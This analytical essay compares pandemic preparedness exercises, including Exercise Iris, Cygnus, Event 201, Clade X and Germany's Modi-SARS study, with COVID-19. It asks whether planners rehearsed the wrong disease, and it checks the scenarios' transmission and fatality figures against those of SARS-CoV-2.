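Scotland held its own MERS exercise in Stirling on 12 March 2018. In the Scottish Government's *Exercise Iris* (2018), the first patient is a 54-year-old woman who has been on holiday in Dubai. Staff at a busy hospital do not take a full travel history, and by the time a colleague suspects MERS she may have had more than 250 contacts. Twelve days after she was admitted, there are 40 confirmed cases and local hospitals have no room for more.

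Participants expected tracing to require more and more staff, and asked Scotland's regional health boards to plan for this. They did not know who could test people outside hospital, or when. They also discussed shortages of protective equipment and fit testing, which checks that a mask seals against the wearer's face. The Scottish Government (2018) concluded that the uncertainty over equipment was "a clear gap in Scotland's preparedness for MERS-CoV and other outbreaks". According to The Herald, it passed the findings in 2019 to NERVTAG, the expert group that advises the British government on new respiratory viruses. Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health who advised the Scottish Government on COVID-19, called the exercise "a lost opportunity" in BBC News' *Coronavirus*.

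### Which exercises shaped the plans

Taken literally, the claim that planners rehearsed the wrong disease is false. In the four years before COVID-19, officials twice practised for a coronavirus, and they discussed quarantine hotels, contact databases and the fit of masks. Part of the fault was that some exercises had more influence than others. Cygnus involved ministers, and a committee of the National Security Council took up its results, whereas Alice was a meeting of specialists. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned of Alice only in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. Its chief executive testified that councils would have planned differently had they known that quarantine might be important. The risk assessment probably explains much of this difference in influence, since it led ministers to expect 750,000 deaths from the kind of disease in Cygnus and a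 few hundred from the kind in Alice.

The MERS exercises were also far too small to simulate a pandemic. Alice's 50 cases had 13 contacts each. At the same rate, 100,000 cases would have 1.3 million contacts, and no participant had to work out how to follow that many people. No exercise in any of the four nations tried mass testing, mass tracing or a lockdown. Hallett also found that nobody in the department or PHE had compared Alice with Cygnus and asked how Britain might slow a new disease capable of causing a pandemic.

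Choosing influenza may not have been the main mistake. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, told the inquiry that assuming the spread could not be slowed was a significantly bigger error. He had an obvious interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it unexamined until the pandemic began. But he has a good argument. Planners who imagined a coronavirus pandemic but assumed that nobody could slow it would still have spent their time on hospital beds and mortuaries. If they had kept influenza and asked how to slow it, they would have wanted much of what Britain lacked in 2020, including laboratories that could rapidly expand testing.

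Events after Cygnus support Hancock on this point. At a meeting in February 2017 attended by the prime minister, Theresa May, ministers agreed that the government should consider asking people outside essential services to stay at home. They also wanted scenarios for pandemics with different characteristics and a study of more radical ways to control transmission. An influenza exercise had therefore led ministers to the right questions. Officials set up a board to continue the work, but its April 2017 plan omitted all three proposals.

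Choosing influenza did, however, make it easier to believe that nothing could be done. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves contact tracers little time. Hine had concluded from the 2009 pandemic that a more severe one would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner and drawn resources away from containment. The strategy's premise was therefore defensible for influenza, but much less so for SARS, which health authorities had controlled in 2003 with tracing, quarantine and home isolation, without a vaccine or an effective treatment. SARS was easier to control than COVID-19, though, because people without symptoms rarely spread it. Whitty told the inquiry that he "half" agreed with the criticism. In his view, officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but they also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

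South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence that preparing for a coronavirus would have helped. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories, and in January 2020 it quickly found and isolated people with COVID-19. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing rapidly and restricted travel early. But both had learned from real epidemics, and it is hard to say how many of the same lessons Britain could have learned from a better-chosen exercise.

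Some of the influenza preparations proved useful in 2020. After Cygnus, officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, and they completed some of the planning for excess deaths. The country also had stockpiles of protective equipment. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, testified that Britain as a whole never ran out, although some places had shortages. Hancock recalled that getting supplies out of the stockpiles quickly was difficult. The weaknesses that Cygnus exposed in hospitals and social care would have mattered in any severe respiratory pandemic.

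The strategy itself was much less useful. Officials had considered it adaptable to other diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But ministers abandoned it in 2020 instead of adapting it. Hallett counts this as evidence that it failed, though she also says it was never properly tested.

### What was foreseeable

Hallett judges that SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, including one on the scale of a pandemic, and that leaving that possibility out of the risk assessments was a fundamental error. She therefore disagrees with the several witnesses and government departments who told the inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far beyond experience that nobody could reasonably have expected it. But she agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown pathogen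 on this scale. She also accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and objects only that planners effectively excluded other pandemic risks.

Part of this judgement is probably hindsight. Jimmy Whitworth, one of those experts, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020, but he said so in 2023. By the end of 2019, SARS had killed 774 people, and MERS had killed fewer than 900 in seven years. Every respiratory pandemic since 1918 had been influenza. Some researchers suspect that a coronavirus caused the "Russian flu" of 1889, but the evidence is uncertain. A planner who could prepare for only one virus would have been right to choose influenza.

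The objection to relying on a single scenario depends much less on hindsight, because people raised it, or something close to it, before the pandemic. In 2010 Hine expressed her unease about worst cases. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that a good risk register should make people think about how to prevent emergencies. He made similar points to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound like a broken record. In 2018 WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities. Officials could have acted on any of this without guessing that the next pandemic would be a coronavirus.

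The planners' best defence is that they lacked the capacity to do more. Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her staff could not have developed several pandemic scenarios. Hallett wants planners to consider a range of diseases that differ in severity and in how they spread, and to set out the possible responses to each and their side effects. That is a lot of work if every scenario needs its own detailed plan. But planning for even one more scenario, in which tracing and isolation might slow the pandemic, would have forced the department to decide how much testing capacity it wanted and who would pay for it.

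## The view that an exercise is not a prediction

The people who wrote the best-known American scenarios reject the idea that a scenario should be judged by how much it resembles COVID-19. Critics who say that leaders ignored the exercises and critics who say that planners rehearsed the wrong disease both rely partly on that test. By January 2020, members of the public were asking whether Event 201, an exercise held the previous October, had predicted the outbreak in China. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had organised the exercise with partners, replied on 24 January in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that they "did not make a prediction" and had said so explicitly at the time. It added that they were not now predicting that the new virus would kill 65 million people, and that their model had used inputs unlike those of the real disease.

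On this view, organisers choose a scenario for the decisions players will have to make. An outbreak that a competent health ministry could stop in a fortnight may well be likelier than a catastrophe, but it would give ministers little to discuss. Proponents therefore think it is unfair to criticise an exercise because its invented virus differed from the real one, just as it would be unfair to criticise a fire drill for assuming a fire on the wrong floor.

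However, the Center's statement also makes a conditional prediction, that the challenges highlighted by Event 201 "would likely arise in a very severe pandemic". It gives no probability that such a pandemic will happen, but anyone can check the prediction once one has. The Center said that the virus and the death toll were not forecasts, so it is fair not to judge it on those, but it did not say the same about its list of challenges.

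### Event 201

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation at the Pierre hotel in New York on the morning of 18 October 2019. The exercise lasted three and a half hours, and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, helped pay for it. The organisers counted about 200 epidemic events a year and named the exercise after the next one, which would be a severe pandemic. According to *Event 201*, the Center's web page for the exercise, experts agreed that it was "only a matter of time" before one of these epidemics became global, which is also a forecast, though it gives no date.

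The 15 players came from business, government and public health. They included George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, Stephen Redd, a deputy director of its American counterpart, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. Others worked for Lufthansa, Marriott, Johnson & Johnson and the Monetary Authority of Singapore. They played a group of leaders whom the world had asked for advice. They watched mock news broadcasts, heard briefings from pretend staff and debated in front of nearly 130 guests.

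In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people. The designers modelled it largely on SARS, but made it easier to catch from people with mild symptoms. It starts quietly on pig farms in Brazil, spreads faster once it reaches hospitals and clinics, and surges in the crowded, poor districts of South American megacities. Air travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. Some countries control it at first, but travellers keep bringing it back, and eventually no country can contain it. For the first few months, the number of cases doubles every week. There is no chance of a vaccine in the first year, and the one drug that helps the sick does little to slow the spread.

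The scenario ends after 18 months with 65 million people dead. By then the pandemic is slowing because fewer people are left to infect. It will continue until there is a vaccine or until 80 to 90 per cent of humanity has been exposed, and will probably become a childhood disease.

The players never had to manage most of the scenario's pandemic. ContagionLive's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* reports that play began three months into the outbreak, with more than 500,000 cases, and that the leaders faced more than 10 million cases by the end. Ten million cases cannot produce 65 million deaths, so that famous toll must come from the epilogue, a video the organisers showed after the last policy debate.

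The four debates covered medical supplies, travel and trade, finance, and communication. In January 2020 the three partners published seven joint recommendations, most of which follow the same division. Their *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020) calls for larger international stockpiles, perhaps modeled on WHO's "virtual" stock of influenza vaccine, which consists of contracts with manufacturers. It also recommends that governments pay for the capacity to make vaccines, treatments and tests quickly, and that they work with airlines and shipping companies to keep the main routes open even in a severe pandemic, if necessary with subsidies and protective equipment for transport workers.

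They expected much of the economic harm to come from "counterproductive behavior of individuals, companies, and countries", and asked bodies such as the World Bank to find more emergency money and make it more flexible. They also wanted someone to identify the parts of the banking system too essential to fail. They recommended that health authorities prepare to flood the media with accurate information, and that media companies give priority to official messages and suppress false ones. The other two recommendations were that companies should agree with governments in advance on how to use company warehouses, networks and staff, and should lobby for spending on preparedness.

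None of the seven recommendations mentions a coronavirus. The designers could have published almost the same document if they had chosen influenza, which is good evidence that they did not regard the virus as the point of the exercise.

### Clade X

The Center had held its previous large exercise, Clade X, in a Washington hotel ballroom on 15 May 2018, also with money from Open Philanthropy. For a full day, ten players acted as a version of the National Security Council, where an American president's senior advisers meet. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* lists nine of them, most with experience close to their roles. Julie Gerberding, a former CDC director, and Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, played their old roles. Susan Brooks, then a member of Congress, played herself. The tenth player, the Center's director Tom Inglesby, played the national security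 adviser. The president was fictional and did not appear.

The fictional virus combines parainfluenza, which usually causes colds, with Nipah, a rare and often fatal virus that attacks the brain. In the story, scientists from a group called A Brighter Dawn have put Nipah genes into a parainfluenza virus to shrink the human population. The group is well funded and has no history of violence, and a splinter faction may be responsible for the release. Eric Toner, who spent a year designing the exercise, based A Brighter Dawn largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Toner told Business Insider that the designers would not reveal how they worked out the virus's construction because they did not want to publish a recipe.

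The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) has published the slides from the day, which show how the story developed over four meetings. The figures for the first meeting come from Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation*.

| Meeting, by date in the story | Cases and deaths worldwide | Main questions for the players |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May, four weeks after the first illness | over 400 and 50 | Suspend air travel from Germany and Venezuela? Send medical teams to Venezuela? |
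| 1 June, six weeks | over 5,000 and 600 | How does an attack change the response? Take federal control of a quarantine in Massachusetts? Bring Americans home from affected countries? |
| 17 June, eight weeks | 34,172 and 7,399 | What to do about hospitals that refuse patients? Send troops to Jordan? |
| 15 September, five months | about 8.7 million and 3.1 million | Who should get the vaccine first? |

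The briefing on air travel is typical of the dilemmas the designers built. Fever screening at airports might miss people incubating the disease, three other countries had already stopped travel from Germany and Venezuela, and 65 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to do the same. But 40,000 people flew from Germany to the United States every week, annual trade with Germany was worth $170 billion, and a ban would break international agreements. In the story, the president suspended travel for four weeks and refused to send the medical teams.

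At the last meeting, a company expected to make 5 million doses of vaccine a month at first. The players could give priority to 29.5 million people in essential jobs, such as health workers and soldiers, or to 85 million who stood to benefit most, such as the old and the very young. They could also hold a lottery. At the initial rate, and with one dose each, it would have taken about six months to vaccinate the first group and about 17 months to vaccinate the second.

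The Center ended the day with six policy goals. It wanted the United States to be able to produce vaccines and drugs for a new pathogen within months, to build up public health at home and abroad, and to have a plan for using every American hospital in a catastrophe. It also wanted an international strategy for dealing with research that makes pandemics more likely, and a national security community that was ready for epidemics. Only the research goal has much to do with the virus's deliberate origin. Toner said a natural pathogen would not necessarily need a different response.

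### How many people Clade X killed

Accounts of the final death toll differ on timing. *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), the press release from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on the day of the exercise, puts the toll at 150 million people "within a year", 15 million of them in the United States. *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* (Sun, 2018), a Washington Post report, gives the same toll after the world had failed to develop a vaccine for 20 months. Business Insider, which interviewed Toner, also gives 20 months.

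The slides do not give the final toll, but they fit 20 months better than the one year in the press release. At the last meeting, five months in, 3.1 million people had died, about 2 per cent of the eventual total, so the rest died in the epilogue, as in Event 201. At the June meeting, the players heard that between half a million and 2 million Americans might die over the next year. Fifteen million American deaths within a year would be more than seven times the top of that range. The briefers in the story had only early data, however, so this does not quite rule out the press release's figure.

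The figure of 900 million, which appeared in many headlines, was Toner's estimate of how many people such a disease might kill if efforts to make a vaccine kept failing, not the outcome of the scenario. One slide plots deaths against the date a vaccine arrives. The designers evidently considered a range of death tolls and chose one for the ending.

### Setting the severity

Inglesby told Sun that the team "didn't want to have a Disney ending" and wanted a plausible scenario, though they knew it would be jarring. Plausible here meant a disease about as deadly as SARS that spread easily outside hospitals. The designers also needed to give every player a problem to handle, and those in charge of defence and intelligence would have had little to do if the virus had only filled hospitals. In Clade X it fills intensive care units near Washington, infects American troops in Afghanistan, causes a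 dispute between a state governor and the White House, and puts the November elections in doubt.

A designer also has to rule out easy solutions. In both scenarios, no vaccine is available for at least a year and no drug stops transmission. People with mild symptoms also spread the disease, so screening travellers for fever cannot stop it.

The story also has to be simple enough to play in a morning or a day. The Clade X script skips three months of the summer and reduces each problem to a page of facts, from which the players make a recommendation. WHO's more recent tabletop package, PanPRET-1, has a similar structure. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, an account of the package's use in four countries, describes its scenario as an influenza outbreak in four stages, each requiring the government and society to act. WHO supplies the scenario as a draft for countries to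 adapt, which would make little sense if it were meant as a forecast.

Because the designers fixed the ending in advance, the players could not have prevented it. Inglesby later wrote that the catastrophe "was not a result of bad choices by the players" and reflected the world's failure to invest in preparedness. The first claim is true, but the exercise cannot establish the second, because the designers wrote the failure into the script. The six goals were also on the slides before any player spoke. The players agreed that a single senior official, above the departments, was needed to coordinate the response, but this is not among the goals' six headings.

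The Center usually describes its exercises with the verb "illustrate", which is about right. The joint recommendations go further and state that Event 201 "vividly demonstrated" gaps in preparedness. Such gaps probably existed, but the evidence for them came from the research behind the scenario and from earlier epidemics.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Leaders may come away with expectations about the next pandemic even if the organisers tell them the exercise is not a prediction. The Center's list of press coverage for Clade X suggests how easily this happens. The Toronto Sun's headline was "Next pandemic could kill a billion people: researchers", and the Daily Mail reported that experts had warned of 900 million deaths. Nautilus later made a similar mistake with Event 201. Even Full Fact, in an article explaining that Event 201 was not a prediction, wrote that participants had "estimated"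 a toll of 65 million, although the designers had supplied that number.

The Center can't blame all of this on careless readers, because it used the scenarios to persuade. Inglesby wanted Clade X to give the Trump administration's new decision-makers "experiential learning". According to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019), the Center helped to stage it again in January 2019 for a commission on health security, and the players included three members of Congress and two senior administration officials. The Center also ran a shortened version for congressional staff with three other organisations. One of them, NTI, says in *Risky Business* that the purpose was to show the need for continued support for work against infectious disease.

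Someone deciding how much to spend needs to know roughly how likely the danger is. If the organisers don't give a probability, the audience will guess one, and the organisers' remarks did not suggest a particular figure. Inglesby called a pandemic like the one in Clade X a "low-probability-but-high-consequence threat". Toner considered the scenario "quite plausible" and said of a deadly pandemic in general, "It will happen, but I don't know when."

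It is harder to show that an exercise changed a leader's decisions. LittleSis' *Miscellaneous Relationships*, an entry in a database of links between powerful people, credits Dark Winter with helping to prompt President George W. Bush's directive on keeping the government running in a catastrophe. But Bush signed the directive in 2007, almost six years after the exercise, and the attacks of September 2001 are a more obvious cause. The influenza scenario in the British risk assessments is a better example of a scenario shaping what officials expected.

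Defenders of the exercises can reply that the remedy is to vary the scenarios. The Center's four large exercises used smallpox twice, then an engineered virus, then a natural coronavirus, so a regular participant would not have learned to expect any one disease. The lesson also stayed much the same across viruses. Pearce (2019) summed it up as "We are nowhere near prepared" in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*, an article for Johns Hopkins University.

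I find this reply persuasive about the choice of virus, but less so about the plot.

In both Clade X and Event 201, every attempt to contain the disease eventually fails, because a successful attempt would have ended the exercise. A minister who relied on both could have concluded, as Britain's planners did about influenza, that nobody can stop a pandemic virus. To correct that impression, designers would have to write some scenarios in which early action works, not just change the pathogen.

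### The claims that Event 201 showed foreknowledge

Some people took Event 201 not just as a forecast but as a sign that its organisers had known about COVID-19 or planned it. There is no evidence for this. Three days before the exercise, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) announced who would take part and invited the public to watch online. A coronavirus was a natural choice after SARS and MERS, and the invented virus had different properties from the real one.

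Science Feedback's fact-check *Simulation exercises such as “Catastrophic Contagion” are a normal part* (2023) says the claims spread mainly because the exercise and the outbreak came so close together. The famous partners, the presence of China's chief disease-control official and the lack of earlier publicity probably helped too. Full Fact found only one major British outlet, the Telegraph, that had covered the exercise at the time, so most people first heard of it after the pandemic had begun.

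The timing is much less surprising given how many exercises there were. If a pandemic had begun at any time between 2017 and 2019, some government or research centre would have rehearsed one within the previous year. Three of the exercises since 2016 (Alice, Iris and Event 201) had involved a coronavirus.

The same claim returned in October 2022, when the Center, WHO and the Gates Foundation held an exercise called Catastrophic Contagion. In its scenario, a new enterovirus, from the family that includes polio, breaks out in South America in 2025 and mostly affects children and young adults. Two YouTube hosts told viewers that Bill Gates and WHO had announced the next pandemic and advised them to plan trips around it, but no new pandemic came in 2025.

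## How the imagined viruses compare with the real one

In January 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that the inputs for Event 201 were unlike those of the new virus. Scientists knew little about the new virus then, but they now know enough to check that claim. Four scenarios include usable descriptions of their viruses. Three are the American exercises Clade X, Crimson Contagion and Event 201. The fourth is a 2012 German government study of a pandemic caused by an imagined virus called Modi-SARS. It was a paper analysis rather than an exercise, but its description of the virus is the fullest of the four.

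*CAPS*, by Adalja and Warmbrod, gives the medical details of Event 201's fictional disease, and slides from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) give those for Clade X. The table's last column describes the first strain of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. A dash marks a property with no comparable figure.

| Property | Modi-SARS | Clade X | Crimson Contagion | Event 201 | SARS-CoV-2 |
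|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | coronavirus | parainfluenza with Nipah genes | influenza (H7N9) | coronavirus | coronavirus |
| Origin | wild animals at markets in Southeast Asia | engineered and released on purpose | bird influenza, China | bats, then pigs, Brazil | first found in Wuhan, origin disputed |
| R0 | 3 (1.6 with measures) | 2 to 3 | "high" | 1.74 | about 2.7 |
| Fatality | 10% of the ill | over 10% of the infected | 0.53% of the ill | 7% of cases | roughly 0.3 to 1% of the infected |
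| Severe illness | 20 to 30% need intensive care | about half severely ill | 7% in hospital | about 50% in hospital | about 3% of the infected in hospital |
| Incubation | usually 3 to 5 days | 5 to 7 days | – | 5 to 7 days | about 5 days |
| Spread before or without symptoms | almost none | mildly ill people spread it | some travellers fly before falling ill | mildly ill people spread it | 59% of transmission |
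| Route | droplets, surfaces | through the air | respiratory | mostly droplets | droplets and fine airborne particles |
| Reinfection | after about a year | – | – | – | yes, common from Omicron onwards |
| Vaccine | after three years | none after 20 months | stockpiled vaccine, poor match | none in the first year | within a year |

### How fast and how quietly the viruses spread

Early estimates of the R0 of COVID-19 ranged from 0.4 to 12.58. *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19* pooled 81 articles and arrived at 2.66 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.41 to 2.94). The designers of Clade X and Modi-SARS therefore got R0 about right. Event 201's virus spread considerably more slowly than the real one. Its cases doubled every week, whereas with an R0 of 2.66 and the same interval between one infection and the next, they would have doubled about every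 four days.

A lower R0 also makes a virus easier to stop. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person, so a country has to prevent a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R0. That share is 43 per cent for Event 201's virus and 62 per cent for SARS-CoV-2. The German planners assumed that measures such as quarantine and school closures would cut transmission by 47 per cent, from 3 new infections per case to 1.6. A cut of that size would have ended the Event 201 outbreak by lowering new infections per case to 0.93, but SARS-CoV-2 would have kept spreading at about 1.4.

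The plot of Event 201, in which no country can keep control, is thus more pessimistic than its virus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) explains that the exercise's model was meant to show how a disease could become a pandemic "in the absence of adequate control measures". The failure of control was therefore an assumption of the model, not a result of the virus's R0.

The descriptions that give an incubation period are all close to the real figure of about five days. They are less accurate about when people become infectious. In Modi-SARS, infected people begin to spread the virus a little over two hours before they feel ill, and only about 2 per cent never have symptoms. In Event 201 and Clade X, people with mild illness can pass the virus on, which is closer to what happened. But more than half of COVID-19 transmission came from people who had no symptoms at the time,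 and none of the four descriptions includes symptomless spread on that scale.

The scenarios were less wrong about the route of transmission. Adalja and Warmbrod expected most spread to be by droplets, with some airborne spread during medical procedures that produce a fine spray. WHO held much the same view of the real virus in March 2020. The Clade X slides say that the virus passes "through the air", which could mean droplets as well as the finer particles that linger in a room.

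### Deaths per case and deaths per infection

Fatality rates are harder to compare, because the exercise designers and COVID-19 researchers often used different denominators. In Event 201, about half of cases need hospital care and about 14 per cent of those patients die, which gives the overall rate of 7 per cent. For COVID-19, WHO reported a crude case fatality rate of 3.8 per cent among the first 55,924 laboratory-confirmed cases. *The disproportionate case–fatality ratio of COVID-19* reports that the worldwide figure rose to 7.2 per cent in late April 2020 and fell to 2.2 per cent by the end of 2021.

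In late April 2020, many countries were testing mainly people who were already very ill, so most infections were missing from the count. As a result, COVID-19 appeared to be almost exactly as deadly as the imagined virus in Event 201, although it was much less deadly.

To estimate the infection fatality rate, researchers test blood samples for antibodies, work out how many people have had the virus, and divide the deaths by that number. The COVID-19 Forecasting Team's *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) drew on 2,073 surveys covering all ages. The results vary a lot between places. *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* (Ioannidis, 2020) found a median of 0.27 per cent across 51 locations, which is among the lower estimates. *Rapid relaxation of pandemic restrictions after vaccine rollout favors growth of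 SARS-CoV-2* assumed 0.68 per cent for people with no previous exposure. *Unexposed populations and potential COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths in European countries* puts the rate close to 1 per cent for some European countries before vaccination.

Event 201's 7 per cent should be compared with these figures, not with the 7.2 per cent of April 2020, even though Adalja and Warmbrod call it a case fatality rate. In the exercise's model, half of all infectious people have mild illness and recover, and the other half have severe illness and either die or recover. Everyone who is infected becomes a case, so the case fatality rate is also the infection fatality rate. On that basis, the imaginary coronavirus was about ten times as deadly as the real one.

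### What Event 201's numbers imply

At a fatality rate of 7 per cent, 65 million deaths imply about 930 million cases, or 12 per cent of the world's 7.7 billion people, which is surprisingly few for a virus that no country can control.

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how many people an unchecked epidemic infects in the end. Call that share of the population z. Each infected person passes on enough virus to infect R0 others, so over the whole epidemic the average person is exposed R0 × z times. If exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R0 z). The people who escape are also the share who were never infected, 1 − z. Setting the two equal gives the final-size equation:

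z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

The equation has no simple solution, but repeated guessing works. With an R0 of 1.74, a guess of 0.70 on the right-hand side gives 0.704, and putting each answer back in leads to about 0.71. Event 201's virus would therefore infect 71 per cent of humanity, or nearly 5.5 billion people. If 7 per cent of those infected died, the toll would be about 380 million, almost six times the figure given in the exercise.

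The equation assumes that people mix evenly, do not change their behaviour and stay immune after infection. Real epidemics usually infect fewer people in a single wave, so the results below, which use a world population of 7.7 billion, are rough upper estimates.

| Virus | R0 | Share infected | Fatality per infection | Deaths if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 201 | 1.74 | 71% | 7% | about 380 million |
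| Clade X | 2 to 3 | 80 to 94% | 10% | about 610 to 720 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, low estimate | 2.66 | 91% | 0.27% | about 19 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, middle estimate | 2.66 | 91% | 0.68% | about 48 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, high estimate | 2.66 | 91% | 1% | about 70 million |

Event 201's story stopped at 18 months, before the pandemic was over, but that is not enough to explain the gap. The pandemic was already slowing because fewer people were left to infect. In an evenly mixing population, that happens only after 43 per cent have had the virus, far more than 12 per cent.

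Another possibility is that the toll does not cover the whole world. The Center's account of global spread refers to 300 of the largest cities. If the model counted deaths only there, 65 million deaths would fit an epidemic that infected nearly all of about 1.3 billion people. That would be 4.4 million residents per city, a plausible average for cities of that rank. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it reconciles the toll with the R0 and the fatality rate. It would also mean that the headline figure excluded most of the world's population.

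Either way, 65 million deaths is near the top of the range for an unchecked COVID-19. The agreement is mostly luck, because the imagined virus was much deadlier than the real one and spread rather more slowly, and the calculation seems to have covered only some of the people at risk. The real pandemic, with lockdowns and vaccines, caused about 22 million excess deaths by the end of 2023.

Clade X's numbers are more consistent with each other. Eric Toner estimated 900 million deaths if no vaccine came, which would require a fatality rate of 12 to 15 per cent among the infected, and the players heard that more than 10 per cent had died. The Center's press release nevertheless described the virus as "moderately lethal".

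The slides also show how much a case fatality rate can vary. Dividing reported deaths by reported cases gives 12.5 per cent at the start of June, 22 per cent in mid-June and 36 per cent in September, when the figure for the United States is only 6 per cent. In the story, the rate rises fastest where hospitals are failing. The worldwide rate for COVID-19 instead fell after April 2020, as countries found more of the mild cases and doctors learned to treat the severe ones.

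### Modi-SARS

The German federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013), a report to parliament, contains the scenario that most resembles COVID-19 in outline. The report describes two reasonable worst cases, a flood from melting snow and a pandemic. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, led the work on the pandemic scenario, which is dated 10 December 2012. At that time, doctors had found the new coronavirus that causes MERS in only six patients.

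The invented virus lives in wild animals in Southeast Asia without making them ill and reaches people through markets. The outbreak begins in February, but health authorities in Asia take several weeks to recognise how important it is. The first patient in Germany is identified in April. Ten infected travellers start the German epidemic, and two of them matter most because they meet so many people. One flies in to staff a stand at a trade fair in a northern city, and the other is a student returning to a southern university town after a semester in China.

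Patients have a fever and a dry cough, and most struggle to breathe. No drug works against the virus. After ten people have died, the authorities begin to isolate patients, quarantine their contacts, close schools and cancel large events. These measures work from day 48 to day 408. The virus mutates, so people who have recovered can catch it again after about 360 days. This causes three waves, which end only when a vaccine arrives after three years.

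| Wave | Days | People who fall ill | Ill at the same time, at the peak | Same peak without measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 411 | 29 million | 6 million | 19 million |
| Second | 412 to 692 | 23 million | 3 million | 6.5 million |
| Third | 693 to 1,052 | 26 million | 2.3 million | 3.3 million |

The three waves add up to 78 million illnesses in a country of 80 million people, some of whom fall ill more than once. At least 7.5 million die of the infection itself. In the first wave, more than 4 million patients need a hospital bed, but Germany has 500,000 beds, many already occupied. The measures delay the peak of the first wave from around day 170 to day 300.

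Much of this came true in broad terms. A new coronavirus emerged in Asia, many of the early patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and travellers carried the virus to Germany before officials understood it. Mutations helped drive later waves, and people caught the virus more than once. Scientists and governments still dispute how SARS-CoV-2 first infected people, so the match on origin is less certain than the rest.

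The scenario's death toll was more than 40 times the roughly 175,000 deaths that Germany reported. A good part of the difference comes from the scenario's fatality rate of 10 per cent, which is about nine times the 1.15 per cent that the Imperial College researchers estimated for a typical high-income country. The remaining factor of about five comes mostly from the number of people infected without any protection. In the scenario, almost everyone in Germany falls ill before there is a vaccine, whereas most Germans had the chance to be vaccinated before they first caught COVID-19.

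The planners also put the fatality of SARS-like illness at around 1 per cent in children and teenagers and 50 per cent in people over 65, but for simplicity their model treated every age group alike. Including the age gradient would have given them more reason to think about care homes. The real virus had a similar gradient, but its fatality was far lower. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) estimated that in New York City in the spring of 2020, the infection fatality rate was 0.06 per cent for adults up to 45 and 4.7 per cent for people over 75.

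In the spring of 2020, members of the AfD, a far-right opposition party, asked the government why it had not done more after the study. In its reply dated 12 May, *Korrekturmaßnahmen zum Bevölkerungsschutz in Pandemiefällen* (Bundesregierung, 2020), the government said that such analyses describe a hypothetical course of an extreme event and are not risk assessments, exercises or forecasts.

The first of these distinctions has a specific meaning in German civil protection, though it sounds evasive in English. A risk analysis is a technical account of what would happen, and a risk assessment is the political step that follows, in which officials decide how much of the risk to accept and what to do about the rest. The government had already drawn this distinction in its 2013 report, so it did not invent it to escape blame. According to the study, nobody could predict which new disease would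 appear, or where and when, though it did assign the event to a broad class of likelihood.

However, the 2013 report also said that an assessment must follow every analysis. In its 2020 reply, the government did not point to one for Modi-SARS. It said that officials had adapted the national pandemic plan in light of the study, but that plan was for influenza. Even if the study was never meant as a prediction, it is reasonable to ask what the government decided after reading it.

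### Deadly coronaviruses and a milder influenza

In Crimson Contagion, by contrast, HHS chose the wrong family of virus but came much closer on severity. In its script, 110 million people fall ill, 7.7 million of them (7 per cent) are admitted to hospital, and 586,000 die, a fatality rate of 0.53 per cent.

These rates are per illness, so they exclude people infected without symptoms. If a third of infections caused no symptoms, the rate per infection would be about 0.36 per cent. Both figures are within the range of estimates for COVID-19 but below the Imperial estimate for rich countries, so the real virus was probably two or three times as deadly for Americans as the imaginary one. That error is still much smaller than those in the coronavirus scenarios.

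The British exercises also featured viruses deadlier than the real one. In Exercise Cygnus, about 1.5 per cent of influenza patients were expected to die, and the National Risk Register's worst case used 2.5 per cent. Both rates are too high, but by much less than those in the scenarios based on SARS. Exercises Alice and Iris used MERS itself, which is deadlier than SARS.

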